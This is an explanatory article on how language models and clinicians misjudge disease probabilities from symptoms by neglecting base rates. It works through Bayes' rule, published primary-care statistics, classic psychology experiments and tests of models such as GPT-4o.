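# Base-rate neglect and overpathologizing in language models' answers to symptom questions

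## What a symptom says about the chance of disease

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. OpenAI says that 40 million users a day ask its chatbot, ChatGPT, about health, a figure Weinstock (2026) quotes in *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?*, a column about her own blood results. Some of these users describe a symptom and ask what might be causing it. A good answer reflects how common the possible diseases are and how often healthy people have the same symptom.

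Models can make two kinds of error when they judge the chance of disease from a symptom. Base-rate neglect is judging how likely a condition is from the evidence while giving too little weight to how common the condition is. Overpathologizing is treating a normal or harmless experience as a sign of disease or disorder. People disagree about how much models do either. One view is that they ignore base rates, and so make rare and serious conditions look likelier than they are. Another is that they have learned base rates quite well and sometimes rely on them too much, which hurts the few people who do have a rare disease. A third is that models are right to warn about unlikely diseases anyway, because a missed case does more harm than a false alarm.

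All of these views rest on the same arithmetic. A person who has had a headache for a few days might ask a chatbot whether it could be a brain tumour. The literal answer is yes, but that is nearly useless because the same answer would apply to almost anyone with a headache. The person needs to know how likely a tumour is, given the headache.

### From a symptom to a probability

The calculation starts from the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of people in a stated group who have a condition. The reference class is the group whose base rate we apply to the person asking, before we know anything else about them.

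Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. The glossary of *Reference intervals and percentiles* (2018) defines sensitivity this way for laboratory tests, but both measures can also describe a symptom. The sensitivity of headache for brain tumour is the share of people with a tumour who have headaches, and its specificity is the share of people without a tumour who don't have headaches.

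A finding's sensitivity and specificity together give its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. The ratio equals the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the base rate, and is simplest in terms of odds. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 9,999, or one person with the disease for every 9,999 without it.

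odds of disease after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Doctors call the chance before the finding the pre-test probability and the chance after it the post-test probability, even when the "test" is only a question about symptoms. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The chance of disease D given symptom S is P(S|D) × P(D) / P(S), and the chance of no disease given the same symptom is P(S|not D) × P(not D) / P(S). Dividing one by the other gets rid of P(S) and leaves

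P(D|S) / P(not D|S) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(S|D) / P(S|not D)]

Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 has some disease, and that 60% of people with the disease get a certain symptom, as do 10% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 10 = 6. The symptom therefore raises the odds of disease from 1:9,999 to 6:9,999, which is a probability of 6 / 10,005, or about 6 in 10,000.

Counting people gives the same result and is easier to follow. Of 100,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 6 of those have the symptom. Of the 99,990 people without the disease, 9,999 have the symptom. So 10,005 people could go to a chatbot with this symptom, and 6 of them have the disease.

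The symptom made the disease six times more likely, but the disease was so unlikely to begin with that it remains very unlikely. Someone who neglects the base rate may answer 60%, confusing the share of ill people who have the symptom with the share of people with the symptom who are ill. That overstates the risk a thousandfold. Someone else may use the likelihood ratio correctly but start from even odds, as though illness and health were equally likely, and get odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

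### Headache and brain tumour in general practice

Those numbers were invented, but researchers have measured the real ones. *The usefulness of symptoms alone or combined for general practitioners* (Ozawa, Brennan and colleagues, 2019) compared the records of 8,184 British adults with a brain tumour and 28,110 patients without one, matched where possible on age, sex and practice. In the six months before the diagnosis, general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) had recorded headache for 14.2% of the tumour patients and 1.8% of the others. The likelihood ratio was 5.7 after the researchers weighted the comparison group to resemble the whole patient population.

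That is almost the 6 of the invented example. The percentages behind it are very different from 60 and 10, but the rule uses only their ratio. The 14.2% also means that most people with a brain tumour had no headache on record.

Of the patients with a recorded headache, 0.2% (2 in 1,000) had a tumour. This share is the positive predictive value, the proportion of positive calls that are correct. It was 0.1% for patients who had a headache but no other neurological symptom. Older studies found similar figures. Hamilton and Kernick's 2007 study of primary-care records, which Ozawa and colleagues cite, gave 0.09% for headache. A 2008 study by Kernick and others followed patients who had seen their doctor about a new headache, and put the risk at 0.08% below the age of 50 and 0.28% above it. Together, these results suggest a risk of 1 to 3 in 1,000 for a headache that someone has taken to a doctor,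 with the low end for a younger person with no other complaint.

Other symptoms change the picture a good deal.

| Recorded in the six months before diagnosis (Ozawa and colleagues) | Likelihood ratio | Tumours per 1,000 patients with the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Headache, no other neurological symptom | 3.6 | 1 |
| Any headache | 5.7 | 2 |
| Seizure | 41 | 16 |
| Headache and nausea | 55 | 20 |
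| Headache and weakness | 122 | 44 |
| Headache and cognitive symptoms, such as confusion | 205 | 72 |

The figures in the bottom rows are less certain than they look. Only four patients in the comparison group had both headache and cognitive symptoms, and only one had headache and weakness. GPs may also have coded just the most worrying of several complaints, which would distort the figures for combinations, but the differences are far too large for coding alone to explain. A chatbot will get much more information by asking whether the person has also been confused, or weak on one side, than from any further detail about how common headaches are. Even in the row with the highest risk, 928 patients in 1,000 do not have a brain tumour, though they may well have something else that needs attention.

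Differences between age groups show why the likelihood ratio and the base rate should be considered separately. Headache was stronger evidence of a tumour in younger patients. Its diagnostic odds ratio, another measure of how strongly a symptom is associated with a disease, was 11.3 in people under 60 and 6.1 in those aged 70 and over. Yet Kernick's group found that the absolute risk was higher in older patients. A headache raises the odds of a tumour by a larger factor in a young person, but those odds start much lower because brain tumours mostly occur later in life. About two thirds of the tumour patients in the British records were 60 or older.

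The few people who do have a brain tumour are not easy to diagnose, because their early symptoms are mostly ones that many other people have for harmless reasons. *Direct access CT for suspicion of brain tumour*, an analysis of how patients reach a brain scan, reports that these patients see their primary care doctor three or more times on average before the diagnosis.

### How often people who are not ill have symptoms

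Normal variation, the range of symptoms, feelings and measurements found in people who are not ill, is wider than most people would guess. In *Somatic Symptoms*, a Danish survey of 36,163 people, 94.9% had been at least somewhat bothered by one or more symptoms in the previous 14 days, and 75.7% by three or more. Tiredness affected 60.7% of them and headache 41.2%. Back pain, neck or shoulder pain, and leg, hip or knee pain each affected about half. Far fewer, 39.6%, had been considerably bothered by any symptom.

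In *What are the demographic predictors and barriers to self-care engagement*, a British survey of 3,255 people, an even higher share, 49.5%, reported a headache within two weeks. Most of those with headaches used a pharmacy product. For most symptoms, only about 2% of respondents consulted a GP.

Surveys like these include people with chronic illnesses, so they somewhat overstate how often healthy people have symptoms. People with symptoms may also be more likely to respond. In another Danish study, *Self-reported symptoms and healthcare seeking in the general population*, only 52.2% of those invited took part, and about nine in ten participants reported a symptom within the previous four weeks. Neither bias could plausibly make nearly everyone report symptoms if symptoms were rare.

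The likelihood ratio of 5.7 applies to headaches that people took to a GP and that the GP thought worth recording. Fewer than 2% of the comparison patients had such a headache recorded in six months. If the chatbot knows only that the person has had a headache in the last fortnight, the evidence is far weaker. Even if everyone with a brain tumour had headaches, a symptom that 41.2% of the population has in two weeks can have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.412, or about 2.4. With the British figure of 49.5%, the maximum is 2.0. Ozawa and colleagues put the number of new primary brain tumours (those that start in the brain) at around 25 a year for every 100,000 people. Doubling that rate to account for the headache gives at most 5 in 10,000.

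The chance of disease in someone who asks a chatbot about a headache probably lies between that of everyone with a headache and that of patients who see a GP about one. The person was worried enough to ask, which most people with a headache are not, and this headache may be unlike their usual ones. But asking a chatbot takes less effort than seeing a doctor, so people who ask are likely to be less ill on average than GP patients. Clinical records therefore don't directly provide the right base rate for them.

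Many symptoms that patients take to a doctor are never traced to a disease, though the share is less certain than some often-quoted figures suggest. Katon and Walker (1998) describe a study by Kurt Kroenke and colleagues of patients who came to a general medical clinic with one of 14 common symptoms. Only 10% to 15% of these patients had an organic diagnosis, meaning a bodily disease that explained the symptom. Another article, *Non-specific symptoms as clues to changes in emotional well-being*, cites a primary-care study in which 16% of symptoms had a clear organic cause and 74% still had no known cause after three years.

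Kroenke's later review more cautiously put the share of common symptoms without a clear disease-based explanation at one third or more, according to HealthDay's *Many Common Symptoms Unrelated to Disease* (2014). In *Symptomatic diagnoses in primary care* (2024), Lehto, Kauppila and colleagues found a lower share in GP records from the Finnish city of Vantaa, where 13.5% of 503,001 diagnoses named only a symptom, such as cough or abdominal pain. They also cite Danish data in which about a third of patients had a symptom and no specific disease.

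Much of the spread comes from what each study counted. The Finnish classification gives back pain a separate code that does not count as a symptom code, while the Danish researchers counted back pain as a symptom. Some GPs may also enter a disease code when they see a familiar pattern, and nearly a tenth of the Finnish visits had no code at all. Lehto and colleagues think their own figure is probably too low. The safest conclusion is that a third or more of common symptoms get no disease explanation. The 74% is one study's result and should not serve as a constant. The lack of an explanation also doesn't mean that nothing is wrong, since some of these people feel very ill and a few may have a disease that nobody has found yet.

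### Why healthy people get abnormal blood results

Measurements also show normal variation. Weinstock went to ChatGPT because her ferritin, a protein that stores iron, was 203.73 micrograms per litre, above the normal limit of 150. Her vitamin B12 was more than double the normal level. Her doctor was offline that weekend, and she wondered whether she was dying.

The Bennett Institute's *OpenPathology* (2019) describes the most common way laboratories set the limit for "above normal", which is to take a healthy reference population and find the interval that contains 95% of its values. So 5% of healthy people fall outside the interval, usually half below it and half above. Because the limit only marks what is unusual among healthy people, it can't be used on its own to estimate how many people with such a value are ill. That requires the base rate and the likelihood ratio, as with a headache.

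Doctors often order many tests on one sample of blood, and the 5% adds up. If 20 results are independent of one another, the chance that a healthy person has all of them in range is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Among healthy people, 36% have every result within the range and 64% have at least one outside it. Healthy people have an average of one result outside the range.

*Abnormal laboratory results*, a guide that works through the same calculation, notes that real results are not independent. Liver tests, for instance, tend to rise together. The average is still one abnormal result per healthy person, but the abnormal results are concentrated in fewer people, so the share with at least one will usually be below 64%. Laboratories could widen the range to cover 99% of healthy people, which would lower the figure for 20 independent tests to 18%, but more sick people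 would then have "normal" results.

A result is more likely to be meaningful the further it lies outside the range and the more related results are also abnormal. One value just past the limit in a panel of 20 is close to what we should expect from a healthy person. A vitamin B12 level of twice the limit is harder to attribute to chance, though it can still have a harmless cause. A chatbot that treats both results as alarming, or dismisses both, discards useful information about how abnormal each one is.

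### Five errors

Someone who complains that chatbots are alarmist could mean at least five different things. These are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A chatbot may overestimate the probability of a disease. If it tells a person with a headache and no other symptoms that the chance of a brain tumour is 5%, its estimate is about 50 times too high, judging by the British records. To show this error, an evaluator has to compare the model's number with an observed frequency for the same reference class. Many answers contain no number, so they can't be checked this way. Showing that the model's figure is higher than a doctor's is not enough, because doctors also overestimate.

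Ranking a rare disease too high is a separate fault, and a model can do it without giving any probabilities. Suppose the chatbot lists possible causes of the headache and puts a tumour second, above migraine. To check this ranking, the evaluator needs to know only which causes are more common. But the ranking is a mistake about frequency only if the list was meant to run from most to least likely, and it is also sensible to list causes from most to least dangerous.

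An accurate answer may still mislead if it names a frightening possibility without saying how likely it is. "Headaches can come from tension, poor sleep, dehydration or, rarely, a brain tumour" is true, but a reader may take "rarely" to mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000. Comparing the sentence with disease statistics will not reveal this problem. Researchers would have to ask people, before and after they read it, how likely they think a tumour is.

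Advice to seek care can be too urgent even when the underlying probabilities are accurate. One chatbot could put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and still send the person to an emergency department that night, while another could put it at 5% and suggest waiting a month. Whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 justifies a visit also depends on the burden of the visit and the harm a delay could cause. A study of care advice therefore needs a standard for how soon each person should see a doctor, and its results are weak evidence of the model's probability estimates.

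The last of the five is calling a normal state a disorder, as when a chatbot tells someone who is tired after a hard month that they have chronic fatigue syndrome. Tests can catch this error by including people who are well. Many medical test questions describe only patients who have some disease, so they measure sensitivity but not specificity and can't reveal that a model finds disease everywhere.

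The omission can be serious even for a model that looks accurate. Suppose 2% of people have a condition, and a model detects it with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of 1,000 people who ask, 20 have the condition, and the model correctly diagnoses 18 of them. It also wrongly diagnoses 98 of the 980 who do not have it. Only 18 of its 116 diagnoses, about 16%, are right, yet the model would score 90% on a test made up entirely of patients with the condition.

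## How doctors use and misuse base rates

Long before people asked chatbots about their symptoms, psychologists had noticed that clinicians misjudge rare conditions. The idea of base-rate neglect came from this research, and researchers have since given language models some of the same questions.

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. This standard is hard to meet when the condition is rare. In the previous section's example, where 2% of people have the condition, a clinician who never diagnoses it is right 98% of the time, while one who relies on the test with 90% sensitivity and specificity is right only 90% of the time.

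A little algebra shows what the test would need. Write p for the base rate. Telling everyone that they are well is correct for a share 1 − p of people, and the test is correct for a share p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity. The test does better when

p × sensitivity > (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The left side is the share of people who get a correct positive result, and the right side is the share who get a false one. So more than half of the positive results have to be correct. At a base rate of 2%, this requires a likelihood ratio above 49, but the test in the example has a ratio of 9.

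This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is a serious limitation. A clinician who never diagnoses rare conditions will make few mistakes overall but will miss the diagnosis in every patient who has one.

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also saw their colleagues mistake a sign's sensitivity for its predictive accuracy. The same mistake turned 6 in 10,000 into 60% in the previous section's invented example.

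### Judging by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, proposed that people judge by resemblance, or "representativeness", which may explain why even trained people make this mistake. A doctor who judges this way rates a diagnosis by how closely the case matches its typical picture, and overlooks that a disease can match a patient's symptoms perfectly and still be very rare.

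One of their experiments used a sketch of a student, Tom W., who was orderly, wrote dull prose and had little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two groups' average rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although a third group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. Yet the psychology students expected predictions from the kind of personality test behind the sketch to be right only 23% of the time.

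The better-known experiment involved engineers and lawyers. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. Nobody needs to know how informative a description is to check the answers. Its likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when we divide one group's odds by the other's:

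odds with 70 engineers / odds with 30 engineers = (70/30) / (30/70) ≈ 5.44

If the group told that 30 of the 100 people were engineers gave a description a 50% chance of being an engineer's, the group told that 70 were engineers should have given it about 84%. The groups' actual averages across the descriptions were 50% and 55%.

One description, of a man called Dick, was written to contain nothing relevant: he was 30, married, able and well liked. The median estimate was 50% in both groups, when it should have been 30% in one and 70% in the other. Without a description, people answered 30% and 70%, so they knew how to use a base rate but ignored it when given an uninformative description. Tiredness is often similarly uninformative, since it fits many diseases and also most people who have slept badly.

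### The Casscells question

In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked people at Harvard Medical School to estimate the chance that a person who tests positive for a disease has it. They said that 1 person in 1,000 has the disease and that the test comes back positive for 5% of people who don't have it. The most common answer was 95%.

The correct answer is about 2%. Of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease, and we can assume the test detects it. Of the other 999, 5% also test positive, which is about 50 people. So about 51 people test positive, and 1 of them has the disease.

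Doctors have not got better at this. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American primary care practitioners the same question, but specified that the test had 100% sensitivity. The median answer was 95%. They also asked for the chance of disease after a negative result. The median answer was 5%, but the correct answer is zero, because a test with 100% sensitivity detects every case.

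Someone who wrongly started from even odds and then applied Bayes' rule correctly would get 95% after a positive result but zero after a negative one. Answering 5% after a negative result suggests a cruder mistake. Many of the practitioners probably read the test as "95% accurate" and assumed that any result had a 95% chance of being right.

### Four patients in primary care

Doctors in a clinic are not given the prevalence of a disease, so most of the survey by Morgan and colleagues described patients and left practitioners to estimate it themselves. The respondents were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and just over half were still in residency, the American period of specialist training. For each patient, they estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians set the correct ranges from published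 evidence, using recent systematic reviews where available.

The first patient was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever of 38.9°C, a productive cough, worsening breathlessness and reduced breath sounds on one side. The second was a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms of breast cancer and no particular risk factors for it. The third was a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, a normal electrocardiogram and no risk factors for heart disease. The fourth was a 65-year-old man who had come about his arthritis and mentioned foul-smelling urine, but had no pain or difficulty urinating. Researchers later gave these cases to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model.

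| Disease and test (Morgan and colleagues) | Median estimate before the test (evidence) | After a positive result (evidence) | After a negative result (evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
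| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

Every median estimate was too high. Morgan and colleagues describe the estimates as 2 to 10 times what the evidence supports, but some were even higher. The median estimate of 5% for breast cancer before any test was at least 16 times too high.

They attribute most of the error to the pre-test probability, as the mammogram answers illustrate. The practitioners' median estimate rose from 5% before a positive mammogram to 50% after it, which multiplies the odds by 19. The published likelihood ratio for a positive mammogram is between 13 and 33, so the update was about the right size. The same update from a correct starting point of 0.3% would have ended at about 5%, inside the evidence range. When the likelihood ratio is calculated from each practitioner's own pair of answers, the median is 44, which is too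 high, but the error in the starting point was much larger.

However, practitioners treated the stress test as much stronger evidence than it is. After a positive result, they raised their estimate from 10% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by 21, when the evidence supports a factor of 2 to 2.7. Their estimate would have been too high even if they had started from the correct probability. A clear mammogram also barely reassured them, and their median estimate did not change.

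The survey contains two failures that people tend to treat as one. In the Casscells question, practitioners had the base rate but didn't use it, which is base-rate neglect in the strict sense. With the four patients, they mostly supplied a base rate that was too high. A doctor who does that could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still alarm patients needlessly. The remedies also differ, because practice at the arithmetic won't help a doctor who thinks that 1 in 20 symptom-free women of 45 has breast cancer.

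These overestimates affected treatment. After a positive urine culture, 71% of practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics to the man whose only urinary symptom was the smell. For the patient with suspected pneumonia, 72.5% would have prescribed them even after a negative X-ray. One participant told the researchers that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine".

The practitioners had some excuses. Many worked in academic centres, where patients are often sicker. Bacteria in the urine without symptoms now count as a separate condition from a urinary infection, so different definitions may explain part of the gap for that condition. Antibiotics can also be appropriate when an infection is only moderately likely, and Morgan and colleagues suggest that the habit of treating such cases may have raised the estimates. I don't think this is enough to explain the breast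 cancer answer, which would require a practice with an extraordinary number of undiagnosed tumours.

Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, adapted the survey for 414 family physicians in Istanbul and found the same overestimation in all six cases. The median estimate for breast cancer before testing was 10%, compared with 0.2–0.3% in the evidence. For cervical cancer it was 5% compared with 0.01%, or 500 times too high. The physicians came closest on COVID-19, estimating 80% before a test compared with 45–56%. Ataç and colleagues credit the health ministry's up-to-date guidance. That may be part of the reason, but when the true figure is about half, an estimate can be at most about twice as high. On the Casscells question, the median answer in Istanbul was 95%.

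### How general is the neglect?

In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) argued that psychologists had exaggerated base-rate neglect. In his reading of the experiments, people almost always use base rates to some degree. They use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the numbers are given as frequencies, and when the base rate is more informative than the details of the case. Even in the engineer and lawyer experiment, people gave the base rate some weight, though too little, because the difference between 50% and 55% was statistically significant but far too small.

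Koehler also objects to calling an answer wrong because it departs from Bayes' rule, since this assumes that the experimenter and the participant have the same base rate in mind. An experimenter can announce that there are 30 engineers, but base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. *Probabilistic fallacies* (1996), a commentary on his article, similarly argues that people who seem to neglect a base rate may be thinking of a different reference class.

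Another commentary, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), accepts much of the critique but defends laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard. In his reply, Koehler suggested asking when people give base rates more or less weight, instead of whether they commit a general fallacy.

Recent work on surgeons supports that approach. Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, gave surgeons eight cases, each with four answers ranked from least to most Bayesian. Of the answers the surgeons chose, 29% were fully Bayesian and about 9% were not Bayesian at all. How a surgeon reasoned in one case was a poor predictor of how the same surgeon would reason in the next.

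The surgeons did worst on a case of wrist injury. The chance of a fracture was 5% before a CT scan, which showed a possible fracture. With 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity, the scan has a likelihood ratio of 3.4, so the chance rises to only about 15%. Just 11% of the surgeons chose the answer with that figure, while 35% relied mainly or entirely on the scan. The other 54% chose an answer saying that the scan made a fracture more likely but not certain. That is also true, so not all of the 89% who passed over the 15% figure were wrong.

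In the opposite case, a surgeon is 99% sure that a piece of bone has died, and then a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity comes back negative. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bone is dead is still about 84%, but only 28% of respondents called it high. Neglecting base rates can therefore make common diseases look too unlikely, just as it makes rare ones look too likely. If a doctor or model overestimates the probability of every disease, base-rate neglect can't be the only cause.

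*The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* (Cai, Ebell and colleagues, 2022) found a milder pattern than Morgan and colleagues did. The researchers told American clinicians how common influenza was among people with flu-like illness and asked them to estimate its probability in particular patients. The estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with those of a published risk score, but 56% were too high and 21% too low. Most of the low estimates were for cases in which influenza was fairly likely.

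Koehler was right, then, that "people ignore base rates" is too sweeping. But his critique is a weaker defense of the cancer estimates in the primary care surveys, which are too high for any plausible group of symptom-free patients.

### Counting people instead of percentages

If the use of base rates depends on how the numbers appear, a better presentation should improve the answers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested this with natural frequencies, which are risks given as counts of people. One of their problems, in percentages, goes like this. The probability of breast cancer is 1% for a woman of 40 who attends routine screening. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. To find the probability of cancer after a positive result, the reader has to work out

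(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

In natural frequencies, 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram. So do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The calculation is 8 / (8 + 95), which gives the same 7.8%. The counts already include the base rate. The 95 is large only because so many of the women don't have cancer.

Sixty students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, worked through 15 problems of this sort. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. The students answered 16% of the problems correctly with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. In a shorter version, which saved a step by giving the total number of positive results or its equivalent in percentages, they answered 28% correctly with percentages and 50% with natural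 frequencies.

These participants were students, but Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians also reached the Bayesian answer 46% of the time when they saw frequencies. Changing only the wording produced a large gain, but about half of the answers were still wrong. Frequencies also help only when the counts are right, so they can't help a doctor whose base rate is 20 times too high. The same limit applies to chatbots that use natural frequencies in their answers.

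### Whose base rate?

Every person belongs to many groups. A 35-year-old woman with a cough is an adult, a woman, a person with a cough, perhaps a smoker, and someone who lives in a particular town in January. Each group has its own base rate for influenza. A narrower group usually fits her better, but its base rate is estimated from fewer people. Choosing among these groups is the reference class problem, and Bayes' rule does not solve it.

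The choice of base rate can matter a great deal. Cai and colleagues described a patient with a cough and chills but no fever or muscle aches. For these same symptoms, they put her chance of influenza at 5% if 10% of people with flu-like illness in the community had it, and at 15% if 30% did.

Base rates can differ between groups because people belong to them for different reasons. In the previous section, the figures for a brain tumour were at most about 5 in 10,000 for anyone with a recent headache and 1 to 3 in 1,000 for people who see a doctor about a headache. Feeling bad enough to make an appointment is also evidence of a tumour, and the second figure already includes it.

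McCauley (1996), another of Koehler's commentators, observed that the only difference between a base rate and information about the individual is which comes first. For example, we can start from the general population and add the headache and the visit to the doctor as evidence, or start from patients who saw a doctor about a headache. Both should give the same answer if we count each fact once. But if we start from the doctor's headache patients and then raise the odds again because the person has a headache, we count the headache twice.

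For people who ask a chatbot, the missing piece is how much evidence the asking provides. In symbols, with D for the disease, S for the symptom and A for asking,

P(D | S and A) = P(D | S) × P(A | D and S) / P(A | S)

If people whose headache comes from a tumour are three times as likely to ask a chatbot as the average person with a headache, the chance of a tumour rises from 5 in 10,000 among everyone with a headache to 15 in 10,000 among those who ask. The chance among those who ask could also be lower than 5 in 10,000, for instance if people with alarming symptoms go straight to hospital.

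That multiplier is difficult to measure because the necessary data are held in different places. The company that runs a chatbot has the conversation but doesn't usually learn what a doctor later found, and many users never see a doctor about the symptom. Clinics have diagnoses, but only for the people who come in. A proper study would have to follow a representative sample of users, including those who felt better and forgot about the symptom, for long enough to detect slow diseases. It would also have to separate people asking about themselves from those asking for a relative, and identify repeated questions from the same person. Its results could become outdated quickly, because a chatbot that mainly attracts worried young adults one year may have many older users the next, and the base rate of most serious diseases rises with age.

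## The case that models ignore base rates

People who describe symptoms to a chatbot rarely mention a base rate. They might write that they have had a headache for four days and that an uncle died of a brain tumour, and the model has to supply the base rate itself. According to the view that models ignore base rates, they fail to do this. On this view, models can apply Bayes' rule when a question contains all the numbers, but when given a description, such as an account of symptoms, they judge by resemblance.

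Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found this pattern in three tests, each supplying less of the necessary information than the last. They tested leading models of mid-2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced these, so the results are dated, but the tests still show what base-rate neglect in a model looks like and how to detect it.

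### When the question supplies every number

The first test had 16 probability questions, most of them adapted from older studies of people. In one, a witness says that an attacker was at least 185 cm tall. Only 15% of people in the city are that tall, and the witness judges height correctly 80% of the time. The chance that the attacker really was that tall is

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) ≈ 0.41

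Most practitioners got the Casscells question wrong. On the same kind of problem, the five strongest models were right 96% of the time on average, while a group of small or outdated models were right 11% of the time. Fewer than 35% of people had answered such questions correctly.

The strong models scored only 39% on a version with two witnesses who disagree, but the answer key seems to be wrong. The second witness, who is right 70% of the time, says the attacker was shorter than 185 cm. If the witnesses make their mistakes independently, this lowers the probability from 41% to 23%. Li and Rui accepted only answers between 40% and 43%, so they may have marked correct answers as errors.

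### A base rate and a description

The second test adapted Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with engineers and lawyers. In the prompt, psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, and written a description of each. The model read one description, of a man called Jason, and gave the probability that he was one of the computer scientists. A second version of the prompt swapped the numbers of computer scientists and humanities professors.

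The answers can be checked in the same way as for the engineers and lawyers. Both versions use the same description, so its likelihood ratio cancels out and only the starting odds matter:

odds with 75 computer scientists / odds with 25 computer scientists = (75/25) / (25/75) = 9

A model that judges only by resemblance will give the same answer twice, for a ratio of 1.

One of the three descriptions contained nothing relevant, like the sketch of Dick in the original experiment. In another, the man enjoyed coding and mathematical puzzles, and in the third he was imaginative, emotional and not very technical. Li and Rui asked each of six models every question 300 times and averaged the answers.

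| Description of Jason | GPT-4o's answer with 75 computer scientists | GPT-4o's answer with 25 | Ratio of odds, GPT-4o | Ratio of odds, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 75% | 25% | 9 | 3 to 9 |
| Typical computer scientist | 78% | 74% | 1.25 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Typical humanities professor | 24% | 24% | 1.04 | 1.0 to 1.6 |

The middle row shows the problem most clearly, because no single likelihood ratio for the description fits both answers. If 78% is right when 75 of the professors are computer scientists, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the description is almost uninformative and the answer with 25 computer scientists should have been 28%, not 74%. If 74% is right with 25 computer scientists, the likelihood ratio is 8.5, and the answer with 75 should have been 96%, not 78%.

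The top row is less impressive than it looks because, when a description contains nothing relevant, a model can answer correctly by repeating the percentage in the question. Even so, Mistral Large answered 50% when the base rate was 25%.

People make the same mistake to a smaller degree. Li and Rui averaged the results of the original experiment and later replications, where the correct ratio was 5.44, and found that people's ratio was about 2 for stereotyped descriptions. On a logarithmic scale, which suits odds because Bayes' rule multiplies them, people made about 40% of the correct adjustment. GPT-4o made 10% of it for the computer scientist and 2% for the humanities professor.

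Changing one word in the prompt fixed this. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o to "compute" a probability instead of "indicate" one, its answers for the typical computer scientist became 95% and 67%, and the ratio rose from 1.25 to about 10. Asking for a "posterior probability" or a "posterior" worked about as well. They tried this only on GPT-4o, but it shows that the model could do the calculation and that it was not prompted to by the ordinary wording, which someone worried about a headache will use.

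### A description and nothing else

The third test is the closest to a symptom question because it supplied no numbers. The models read a description of Adam, a quiet graduate student who is curious about plants, loves animals and enjoys puzzles, and estimated the chance that he was studying agricultural and veterinary science, business administration or computer science. In separate conversations, they estimated how many American graduate students were in each field and how similar Adam was to a typical student in that field.

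GPT-4o estimated that about 2% of graduate students study agricultural and veterinary science, but gave Adam a 44% chance of being one of them. When the question also listed other fields, its estimate for Adam rose to between 62% and 70%. Raising the probability from 2% to 44% requires a likelihood ratio of nearly 40. When Li and Rui asked for the two probabilities that make up that ratio, GPT-4o gave 81% and 75%. Their ratio is about 1.1, which would have left Adam's chance at roughly 2%. Across the five models in this test, the correlations between stated probabilities and similarity ratings ranged from 0.90 to 0.98.

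These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. They come from one description and three fields, and Li and Rui wrote the description to fit the smallest field. The likelihood ratio of 1.1 is also doubtful, since an interest in plants and animals must be more common among future vets than among business students. To get this ratio, the models were asked, oddly, how likely the sketch was to be about Adam if he was in the field, rather than how many students in the field would fit the sketch. If the true ratio is 10, Adam's chance is about 17%, so 44% is still far too high, but the error is much smaller than the models' own figures imply.

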